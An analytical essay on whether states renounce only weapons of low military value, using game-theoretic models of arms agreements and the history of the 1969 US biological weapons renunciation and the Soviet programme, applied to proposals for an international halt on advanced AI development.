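# Military value and the record of agreements to restrain weapons

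## The claim that states give up only weapons of little use

Arms control is the practice by which states agree to restrain the weapons they build, keep or use. It is the exception. States mostly compete in military technology without any such agreement, since agreeing takes trust and armed rivals have little of it. Still, the exceptions go back a long way. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed small exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list seventeen separate years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss further restraints. (Both authors worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

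Some of the resulting treaties held and others broke down in the next war. An old explanation, the military-value claim, is that states give up weapons that are of little use to them, and either cap the ones they value or leave them unrestricted. The claim now also features in arguments about artificial intelligence, where several proposals would have states agree to a halt, meaning that they stop training or developing AI systems beyond some capability. If armed forces want those capabilities, and if the claim is true, a halt looks unlikely. How unlikely depends on how strong a version of the claim history supports.

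### What an agreement can restrain

Agreements can restrain a weapon at several stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) acts early, by trying to keep the technology behind nuclear weapons from spreading. Other treaties let states have the technology but forbid them to develop or possess the weapon, as the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 does for anti-personnel landmines. Others cap numbers, as New START did for American and Russian strategic nuclear arms until its recent expiry. Rules on use apply during war. In the First World War, maritime law allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after surfacing, giving warning and taking the crew aboard.

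Restraint can also be tacit or one-sided. The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint over neutron bombs without signing an agreement. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it.

For the military-value claim, the distinction that counts is between renunciation and limitation. Renunciation gives up a whole class of weapon: parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may hold no biological weapons at all. Limitation caps the number, size, place or use of a weapon that states keep: under New START both sides retained large nuclear arsenals below an agreed ceiling. A cap on a prized weapon is just what the claim predicts, so New START is no counterexample to it. A total ban on a prized weapon would be. (A ban on use alone, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925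 on poison gas, is a limitation by these definitions, because its parties could keep their stocks.)

### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the claim is that states renounce a weapon only when its military value is low or mutually cancelling, meaning that the weapon would help either side if only that side had it but leaves both no better off once both have it. On this view, revulsion, good drafting and public pressure are never enough to remove a weapon worth more than that. The claim does not imply that states will renounce every weapon of low value by agreement, since they don't need a treaty to give up a bad rifle.

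M. W. Royse came close to the strong form of this claim in 1928, when he wrote about the Hague peace conference. The delegates kept high explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes as legitimate means of war. They condemned expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and free balloons, which he thought useless. He concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (reprinted in Crootof 2015, *The Killer Robots Are Here*).

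The weak form of the claim is that military value is the largest of several factors. On this view, a prized weapon is much harder to ban than a marginal one, but enough pressure from other factors can still lead to a ban. Lamberth and Scharre take this position in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, stating that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

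One clear case of a state renouncing a weapon it prized would disprove the strong form of the claim. The weak form is consistent with several such cases, which makes it more believable but also harder to test, because anyone who can appeal to enough other factors can explain any outcome after the fact.

### Three published versions

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the law professor Watts (2015) reviews the record from poison to nuclear weapons and identifies six traits that bear on whether states will regulate a weapon. The first is effectiveness, which he divides into access (reaching enemy forces that were previously unreachable) and dominance (the capacity to win wars). Incendiary weapons provide access because they can burn out entrenched defenders in a way few other weapons match. Despite long campaigns against them, they remain lawful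 against enemy combatants, with limits on their use near civilians. Gas can also seep into a fortified position, but it lingers, costs more, acts slowly and may blow back on the side that released it.

His other five traits are novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Novelty has a mixed record. States take a long time to prohibit weapons that are already widely deployed. They have done little to regulate weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat, but they readily banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the position of whoever is strong, provoke campaigns for a ban that nearly always fail, as the medieval church's ban on the crossbow did. Disruptiveness looks like effectiveness from the losing side's point of view. Notoriety, meaning public disapproval, favours regulation.

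Watts cautiously holds the weak form of the claim. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important factor, but that political, cultural or religious considerations may outweigh every technical trait on his list. He adds that a weapon can be hard to ban and still be open to limits on its use.

Crootof, also a lawyer, takes up the narrower question of what makes an outright ban succeed, where success means that states enact the ban and that it then limits use of the weapon. Her eight factors are:

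- the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- other means exist to the same military end;
- the prohibition is clear and narrow;
- earlier regulation exists;
- the public and civil society are engaged;
- enough states, and the right ones, are committed.

Not all of these factors help much to explain why bans succeed. Advocates of nearly every modern ban allege superfluous injury, so the allegation adds little to a ban's chances. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate, but the states that hold them have not given them up. She writes that state commitment is the best indicator of success, which is true but nearly restates the outcome.

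Usefulness appears twice in her list, because whether a state has other means affects how much a weapon adds to its arsenal. Armies could give up lasers that blind permanently because lasers that dazzle temporarily do much the same job. She finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unique in what they could do. She nonetheless rejects the strong form of the claim, that states give up only weapons of little use. Chemical weapons had proved useful in many situations, and the ban on them is among the more effective in existence.

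Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. That is fair to Watts, but Crootof says in a note that she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors. Her list also calls for caution because it rests on the nine cases in her appendix, and eight factors can fit almost any pattern of outcomes across nine cases. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, later merged her factors with those of Watts into twelve conditions. One of these, that others can identify violations, was not a separate entry in either earlier list.

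Scharre and Lamberth rearranged this material under two headings. Desirability is whether states want the restraint, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, a broad term covering cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, and danger to the political order or to stability in a crisis. Military value matters most. Feasibility is whether the restraint can work, and it has four main parts: clarity about what the agreement forbids, states' ability to comply, their ability to verify that others comply, and the number of states that must cooperate. Arms control is most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high. The model has no numbers and no rule for how much horribleness offsets how much military value.

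Their main illustration compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet the nuclear powers keep them because they are uniquely effective. But Scharre and Lamberth also call it oversimplified to say that bans are infeasible for any weapon with military value, and they cite gas as a counterexample. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Most states have still refrained from using it, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they expect an enemy to reply in kind. Neither lawyer's list has a separate entry for this fear of reprisal, but the "mutually cancelling" half of the military-value claim covers it, since a weapon that is useful to one army can be worth little to it once the other army responds with the same weapon.

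### From the record to doubt about an AI halt

*The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* applies the claim to AI. It argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to restrain because they had limited strategic value, while nuclear weapons are difficult to eliminate because their value is high. AI has extreme military and economic value, so it should be harder to restrain than any of them. The military part of the argument, including the steps that usually go unstated, is as follows.

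1. States have renounced weapons mainly when the military value of those weapons was low or mutually cancelling. They have limited the weapons they prized, or left them alone.
2. Value explains this pattern. Prized weapons did not escape renunciation merely because they were also harder to define, inspect or negotiate over.
3. Armed forces prize the AI capabilities that a halt would deny them, and would go on prizing them after a rival had them too.
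4. A halt requires states to renounce those capabilities, and a mere limit on them would not amount to one.
5. AI is enough like past weapons for the same motives to govern.
6. So states are unlikely to agree to a halt, or to keep to one.

If premise 1 takes the weak form, the conclusion is only that a halt is unlikely, and one could still happen in a case that is frightening enough or easy enough to verify. Only the strong form would justify saying that a halt cannot happen.

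Evidence against premise 1 would be states renouncing weapons that they rated highly, could not replace, and found valuable even when a rival had them too. The rating has to come from war plans, budgets or doctrine that predate the decision. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the renunciation itself is taken as proof that the weapon was worth little. Crootof lists the Mine Ban Convention as a possible exception to the claim, because the United States had long argued that mines were useful but undertook in 2014 to stop producing or acquiring them. In a footnote, she cites another scholar, Bonnie Docherty, who attributes the convention's success partly to the declining usefulness of mines. Whether the treaty counts against the claim therefore depends on whose rating is used.

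Premise 2, the causal premise, would be weaker if weapons of similar value had met different fates because of clear drafting or a small number of parties. Aircraft and submarines are the contested cases. Watts argues that states refused to restrict them because they could reach an enemy that nothing else could. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to the form of the rules, which allowed some uses and forbade others and proved unworkable in battle. They suggest that a complete ban might have succeeded in the 1920s. That can't be tested, but if they are right, military value explains less than the premise requires.

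Either of two findings would weaken premise 3. Systems beyond the agreed threshold might add little military value to the systems that armies would keep. Much of what *The Tragedy of Productivity* counts as military value, such as intelligence analysis and logistics, may not need systems beyond the threshold. Or governments might conclude that they would rather nobody had such systems than that everybody did, which would make the capability mutually cancelling. Scharre and Lamberth also thought in 2022 that armed forces were investing less in AI than the talk of a "game-changing" technology suggested. That observation is now dated, and in any case whether a state will sign depends on how much military value it believes the technology has.

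Whether a halt amounts to renunciation depends on its text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft treaty that would bar its parties from developing artificial superintelligence by any means, which is renunciation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a system. Better data and algorithms would still bring progress under the cap, and the parties would raise it in steps as conditions allowed. That is a limitation, and states have accepted limitations on weapons they prized. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because a cap low enough to keep a coveted capability out of reach requires the same sacrifice as a ban.

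Some differences between AI and the older cases favour a halt, which counts against premise 5. Lamberth and Scharre think that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces have come to rely on it. The 2025 draft treaty cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology in advance. Crootof had already objected to using that precedent for autonomous weapons, because with lasers states knew exactly what they were giving up and already had a substitute. Fear could be another difference. Finke argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led NPT members to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive, and he assumes that governments ready to negotiate over AI would be similarly afraid. The NPT is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it let five nuclear powers keep their weapons.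 It would be much better evidence if a leading AI power opened its own data centres to inspection out of similar fear.

Other differences make a halt harder for reasons unrelated to military value. A state could change an AI system's software as soon as inspectors left, far more easily than it could build missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* describes greater openness about military AI as a hurdle that currently seems insurmountable for the states concerned. A halt could therefore fail because it could not be verified, even if the governments involved saw no military gain in the forbidden systems. Such a failure would not support the claim that states give up only weapons of little use.

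## What a weapon is worth when one side has it and when both do

How useful a weapon is depends partly on who else has it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would neutralise each other, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building, since that at least prevented Russia from being the only one with a railway. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

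A weapon's sole-possession value is what it gains a state whose rival lacks it. Its mutual-possession value is what it is worth, after costs and risks, once the rival has it too. The railway had a high sole-possession value, but its mutual-possession value was below zero. A general staff would also want to know a weapon's marginal value, which is what it adds to the weapons the state already has.

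People who say that a weapon had "low military value" may mean that it would not have helped even an army that had it alone, that it would have helped only until the enemy got it, or that the army already had something that did the same job. The difference matters for the military-value claim because an army has no reason to go without a weapon of the second kind unless it expects the enemy to go without it too. The third sense, marginal value, applies to both of the others, because a state with a full arsenal should judge a new weapon by what it would add, whether that state alone would have it or both sides would.

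### The game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to acquire a weapon or abstain. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival abstains | Rival acquires |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −L |
| State acquires | A | −C |

A is the sole-possession value, L is the loss to a state that abstains alone, and C is the loss to each side when both have the weapon, so the mutual-possession value is −C. If A and C are positive and L is larger than C, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival abstains, a state gains A by acquiring the weapon and nothing by abstaining. If its rival acquires the weapon, the state loses C by acquiring it too and L by abstaining. Each state therefore does better by acquiring the weapon, regardless of what the other does, and both lose C when they would have lost nothing if both had abstained.

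*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) describes the simplest version of the two sides' shared interest, which is that each could save money by not doing things that "tend to cancel out" when both do them.

C covers more than money, though. Schelling and Halperin (1961), in *Strategy and arms control*, thought the most mischievous feature of the strategic weapons of their day was the enormous advantage they might give, if war came, to whichever side started it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains that a peaceful state that thinks war likely could rationally attack first because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Such a weapon can serve one side very well and still leave both in more danger, so A and C are both high.

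C may not be positive. Some believers in nuclear deterrence think that two states are safer with secure nuclear forces than without them. For them C is negative, and if both governments think this way, no bargain to renounce the weapon is possible, because each would expect to be worse off. Schelling came fairly close to this view. He called stable deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world, but he doubted that a disarmed world would stay peaceful, since states could always start to rearm. The sign of C therefore depends on what one expects to happen if neither side has the weapon. Schelling still thought the two sides could agree on much about the weapons they kept, such as making their forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack and less in need of striking quickly.

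A bargain is therefore possible when A is high, but not when C is negative. This is why the argument against an AI halt depends on the assumption that armed forces would still want a capability after a rival had it.

C can also be too large for a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual possession is worse even than being the only state without the weapon, the game becomes the one known as Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will acquire the weapon regardless, so that the other gives way. Fear of mutual possession therefore helps an agreement only up to a point, beyond which the more reckless government can exploit the other's fear.

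If A is zero or negative but L exceeds C, each state wants the weapon only if the other has it. Jervis treats this as a version of Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat best if everyone stays at his post, and each has reason to leave only if he doubts that the others will stay. Reassurance may therefore be enough to keep both states from acquiring the weapon. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that feels perfectly safe still gains by cheating, so restraint requires some penalty that would leave it worse off if it cheated.

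### Keeping an agreement when cheating takes time to find

If the two states play only once, both acquire the weapon. Jervis notes that this no longer follows when the game repeats indefinitely. A state that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

Let d be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If a period is a year, a government with a d of 0.9 values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain today. Impatience lowers d, and so does doubt that the arrangement will last. Some doubt is always justified, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Now suppose both sides have agreed to abstain, but one cheats and has the weapon alone for k periods, after which its rival acquires it too and keeps it for good.

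The cheat collects A in each of the first k periods. The present value of those gains is A(1 + d + … + d^(k−1)), which equals A(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). After that it pays C in every period, and the present value of those payments is C × d^k/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is worth 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when A(1 − d^k) is no larger than C × d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ A/(A + C)

The units of A and C are arbitrary, so the values below are only illustrations.

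| A | C | k | Smallest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last row shows that the condition depends on the ratio of A to C. A weapon ten times as valuable is no harder to restrain if mutual possession is also ten times as harmful. Evidence that generals badly wanted a weapon is evidence about A. It is little help in judging whether a bargain could have held unless we also know what they thought of the enemy having it.

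With C fixed, an agreement on a more valuable weapon needs faster verification. A state with a d of 0.96 and a C of 1 will keep an agreement on a weapon with an A of 2 even if cheating would go unanswered for nine periods. If the weapon has an A of 20, the state will keep the agreement only if cheating would be answered within one period.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which a secret effort to arm may fail and may go unnoticed by the other side. The stronger the temptation to cheat, the better the monitoring has to be. The paper adds that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because cheating shifts the balance of power more when the permitted number is zero. Weapons have a higher marginal value when a state starts from none, and Schelling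 had made much the same point in 1960 about a world with few arms. If the model is right, a weapon's value determines how much inspection is enough, so value and difficulty of inspection are not separate explanations of why states did not renounce the weapons they prized.

States can reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing a large exchange into small ones. Jervis, who takes the idea from Schelling, explains that each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. Suppose two states give up a weapon with an A of 20 in ten equal steps. Cheating on one step gains about 2 per period, and if it still forfeits all of C, the d needed to deter it falls from 0.95 to 0.67. Cheating on the final steps probably gains more than cheating on the early ones, however, because a hidden stock matters most when both sides have almost nothing left.

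None of this requires a signed treaty. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a formal agreement or any right of inspection. He thought that each would probably resume if the other did, and he regarded that expectation as the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. (The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.)

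The delay k runs until the rival responds, and discovering a breach does not guarantee a response. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Those consequences might come from world opinion, from the political reaction of the injured country, or from military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement. They might also go beyond restoration, but the condition above assumes only restoration. A harsher response would in effect add to C, and a government that hesitated over the evidence would lengthen k.

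L does not appear in the condition because the victim bears it. It matters to a state that is deciding whether to abstain and suspects its rival of planning to cheat from the first day. If d is 0.9, k is 1, A is 2 and C is 1, and a rival without such a plan will abstain until it sees a breach, then abstaining is the better choice when the chance of facing a cheat is below about 78 per cent for an L of 3, or below about 13 per cent for an L of 50. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe. His example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents put L lower, because they thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

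### When one breach is decisive

The derivation depends on the victim still being able to catch up. If k periods of sole possession let the cheat win a war outright, or stop its rival from ever building the weapon, the cheat gets A in every period and never incurs C. No value of d then makes the agreement worth keeping, because the cheat faces no later punishment. A more patient state has even more reason to cheat, since it gives more weight to the years of dominance ahead.

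If the victim has only a probability m of catching up, and the cheat otherwise keeps A for good, the condition becomes m × d^k ≥ A/(A + C). If A is 2 and C is 1, m must be at least 0.67, however patient the cheat is. If A is 20 and C is still 1, m must be at least 0.95.

Coe and Vaynman's conclusion seems at first to contradict this. In their model, a deal can survive even if one side could quickly acquire a decisive capability and the other would respond slowly and badly, provided that monitoring can be made perfect and gives the monitoring side no military advantage. A breach that the other side sees at once brings no head start, so k is zero in the notation used here. The breach only starts the contest that would have taken place without a deal, on the same terms, and both sides prefer the deal to that contest.

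Those conditions are hard to meet. Perfect monitoring might require inspectors who can go anywhere at any time without notice, and a state may fear that they will also find targets for an attack. The argument also holds only if the honest side responds as fast as it would have without a deal. A state that dispersed its engineers to comply, while its rival kept a related civilian industry, would start the contest further behind. The exception for decisive weapons therefore still applies wherever poor monitoring or the other side's loss of capacity can give a cheat a useful head start.

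### What the game leaves out

Real states are unequal, so each has its own A, L and C, and the condition has to hold for each of them. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became dangerous, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and could not wait. Austria's L was much higher. A state well ahead in some technology may have a large A and little fear that its rival alone will get the weapon, which gives it less reason to stop. Even between equals, a restriction may hurt one side more than the other. Schelling suggested putting several measures into one package so that their biases offset each other, though a larger package presumably takes longer to negotiate.

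When an agreement has more than two parties, each state has to consider how many of the others might combine against it. If it builds weapons to match one state that cheats, those weapons also threaten the states that kept their word. Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, complained about small states that bought large warships which might one day join Britain's enemies: "It is sport to them. It is death to us."

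Domestic politics changes the payoffs too. Jervis observes that a military-industrial complex may value arms for their own sake, whereas pressing needs at home make an arms race look more expensive. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it. He also thinks that leaders of today's great powers, unlike Cold War leaders after the Cuban Missile Crisis, do not see the lack of an agreement as very costly, which in the game means they believe that C is small. Even leaders who want a deal may hide it for fear that the other side will demand political concessions in return, and a game with only two choices cannot represent this bargaining.

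Governments base their decisions on estimates of A, often before anyone has used the weapon in war, although the analysis so far treats A as a known number. These estimates can change quickly. Schelling warned that a satellite that looked like a friendly source of warning one year might look like a targeting aid for a surprise attack the next.

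## Biological weapons, renounced as adding little to a nuclear arsenal

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease-causing microbes to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. He ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks and confine their research to defence. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He made none of this conditional on what other countries did. The American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, as Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wrote in *Biological warfare* (2000), a review for Issues in Science and Technology. By the late 1960s the army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with anthrax, tularemia and five other agents, and stored them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in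 Arkansas.

A state that gives up a working weapon without getting anything in return presumably sees little value in it. The secret papers of 1969 mostly support this, but much of their reasoning applies only to a country that already has nuclear weapons.

### The review of 1969

Pressure for a decision came largely from outside the armed forces. The use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam had brought the United States heavy criticism, and in 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had killed about 3,000 sheep. Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), emphasises television reports in early 1969 that made the public more aware of the programmes. Britain was proposing a separate ban on biological weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in closed session to hear Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, explain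 the subject.

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a study by the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. He did so because he expected more criticism, according to Wampler's guide to the declassified papers, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). The request was supported by Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author on *Strategy and arms control*, who was by then on the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May.

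Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent him papers arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use to the United States. A group of outside experts also wrote to Kissinger on 25 August, asking for thorough study and debate before the government announced a position (Meselson Archive, 1969). In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pressed Kissinger to adopt a scientific panel's advice that the country renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks.

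Laird favoured research for defensive purposes only. He also wanted officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". According to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he told his staff that it lumped together two separate programmes. Separating them made it easier to drop the biological programme while keeping the chemical one. Nixon's first instruction in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, was to abolish the joint term.

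National Security Council staff summarised the choices on biological weapons for a meeting on 30 October and noted which parts of the government supported each.

| Option | Staff assessment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Unacceptable political costs, no offsetting military advantage | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only incapacitating agents | High political costs, possible advantage in wars with "third world" forces if the United States used them first | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
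| Research for both offence and defence | High political costs, doubtful offensive use | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | The threat does not call for an actual capability | Everyone except the Joint Chiefs |

The Joint Chiefs, who lead the armed services, were the only dissenters. The word "possibly" suggests that the staff did not know how much of the arsenal they wanted to keep.

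The staff saw "no clearly defined military utility" in lethal biological weapons. Their effects were hard to predict and to confine to a target, and in an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. They were too slow for retaliation, because the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver its own, and then wait for the enemy population to fall ill. The United States also gave up incapacitating agents, although these might have helped a country if it alone had them and used them first against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

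These ratings alone would be weak evidence, since the officials who made them were looking for a way out of a political problem, but other facts support them. After 25 years of work, the government still had no coherent policy on when to use the weapons. Its stocks included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, though the staff believed that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. The Joint Chiefs thought that only one toxin, an incapacitant, deserved more research. Wampler finds it remarkable that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

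The public was angry about the herbicides, the tear gas and the agent that killed the sheep, which were all chemical. Yet Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept lethal chemical ones for retaliation, so public anger alone does not explain his choice. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have hoped to deflect criticism of the war while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important. If so, he gave up some weapons because of the criticism, and chose the biological ones because they had less military value.

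### Field trials that suggested the weapons worked

The staff's doubts about reliability are hard to reconcile with the army's own experiments. In 1964 the United States carried out Operation Shady Grove, a series of 20 night-time tests in the middle of the Pacific. In each test, a Skyhawk attack aircraft released infectious bacteria from a spray tank, and a steady breeze carried the cloud over caged rhesus monkeys on five tugboats, spaced in a line up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. Tucker's review treats this as proof that attacking a whole city's population was feasible.

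Tucker also calls Nixon's public reasons "demonstrably false". Nixon had said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. Tucker replies that field trials had shown the agents to behave fairly predictably in a wide range of weather, and that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

Tucker is right about the epidemics. His case on predictability is weaker, because a steady wind over open sea is about the easiest setting for such a weapon, and streets and buildings would disturb the cloud. The trials also support one of the staff's objections, since a cloud that stays infectious for 60 miles is hard to confine to its target. They had no bearing on the other two objections. However well the spray tanks worked, the victims would still take days to fall ill, and the United States would still have nuclear weapons that could destroy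 the same city at once.

The trials rule out the possibility that the weapons had low value because they would have failed to kill people. Ed Regis, the science writer whose history Tucker was reviewing, still considered them "exceedingly poor weapons" for anyone, because a silent, slow attack lacks the display of force that makes an enemy surrender. Tucker is not persuaded. He thinks an invisible weapon could frighten an enemy more, and he points out that delayed effects suit sabotage. The NSC staff did not think covert use could achieve strategic military objectives, but they accepted that it could kill a large part of the American population.

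### A cheap weapon in the hands of poorer states

The 1969 papers show that biological weapons add little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. They could add much more for a poor country, which may have no other means of killing people on that scale. The NSC staff described biological agents as relatively inexpensive and thought that virtually any industrial nation could produce them.

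This gave the United States a further reason to renounce biological weapons. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" with which hostile Third World countries could offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon's statement was partly a message that biological weapons were not worth the effort, which was misleading because the secret trials had shown their power to kill.

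There is little evidence that Nixon deliberately misled anyone, though the proliferation motive is plausible. The NSC staff also described biological weapons as unreliable and uncontrollable in a top-secret paper for their superiors. They may have been wrong, but they were not trying to fool foreign governments. Their summary did not list the danger of poorer states acquiring the weapons among the reasons for giving them up.

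If the motive was real, it complicates the military-value claim. In the two-state game, the United States had a small A, because sole possession of biological weapons would have added little to what its nuclear weapons already provided. But it would have lost a good deal if many other states had acquired them. A strong state in that position benefits from a general ban because the weapon is valuable to others. The military-value claim then explains why the United States was willing to sign, but a non-nuclear state that signed may have given up more, unless it had no wish or ability to build the weapons.

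### The convention of 1972 and its lack of inspections

Nixon's decision led quickly to a treaty. Limiting research to defence was the only option that would let the United States support the British draft treaty, and Nixon endorsed the draft's aims in the same decision. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

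Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, and they must destroy what they have or convert it to peaceful use. The convention does not list forbidden microbes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not in a quantity or for a purpose that has no peaceful justification.

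Inspecting for biological weapons is difficult because the technology also has civilian uses. A fermentation tank that produces vaccines, for example, can also produce a weapon. An inspector can count missile silos, but with a tank he would have to judge what the owner intends to do with it. The Soviet Union had also resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades. Instead of requiring inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

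Washington probably found these terms tolerable because biological weapons had little military value to it. The NSC staff had concluded that the foreign threat did not require an American biological capability, so the United States would lose little (a small L in the notation of the game) by abstaining while the Soviet Union cheated. A government can accept a promise it cannot check if it does not expect to suffer much when the other side breaks it.

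Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler reports that the stock could have sickened or killed millions of people. The president could not be sure that his own intelligence service had complied, and a foreign government had even less chance of verifying it.

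### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and it expanded the work after signing the convention in 1972. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and operated alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. He said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single wartime production run. These are one defector's figures, but other evidence leaves no doubt that the programme was far larger than the American one had been.

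In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team identified 66 deaths, but the true number may be somewhat higher because the Soviet security service had confiscated the hospital records.

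American officials suspected a breach soon after the outbreak but could not prove it until people from inside the programme came forward. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the offensive programme had continued after 1972 and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its facilities, but the visits petered out in the mid-1990s, before any outsider had seen the main military laboratories.

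### Why Moscow kept a weapon that Washington gave up

The Soviet Union was a nuclear power too, so by the American argument biological weapons should have added little to its arsenal. Evidently Soviet leaders did not see it that way. According to Alibek, planners intended some agents, including smallpox, for missiles aimed at American cities in a total war, which is the use that the NSC staff had written off as redundant. What Soviet commanders expected to gain from this is still poorly documented. Some of the programme's growth may have had little to do with military value, since tens of thousands of people depended on it for their jobs. (Tucker attributes the survival of the American programme after 1945 partly to bureaucratic momentum.)

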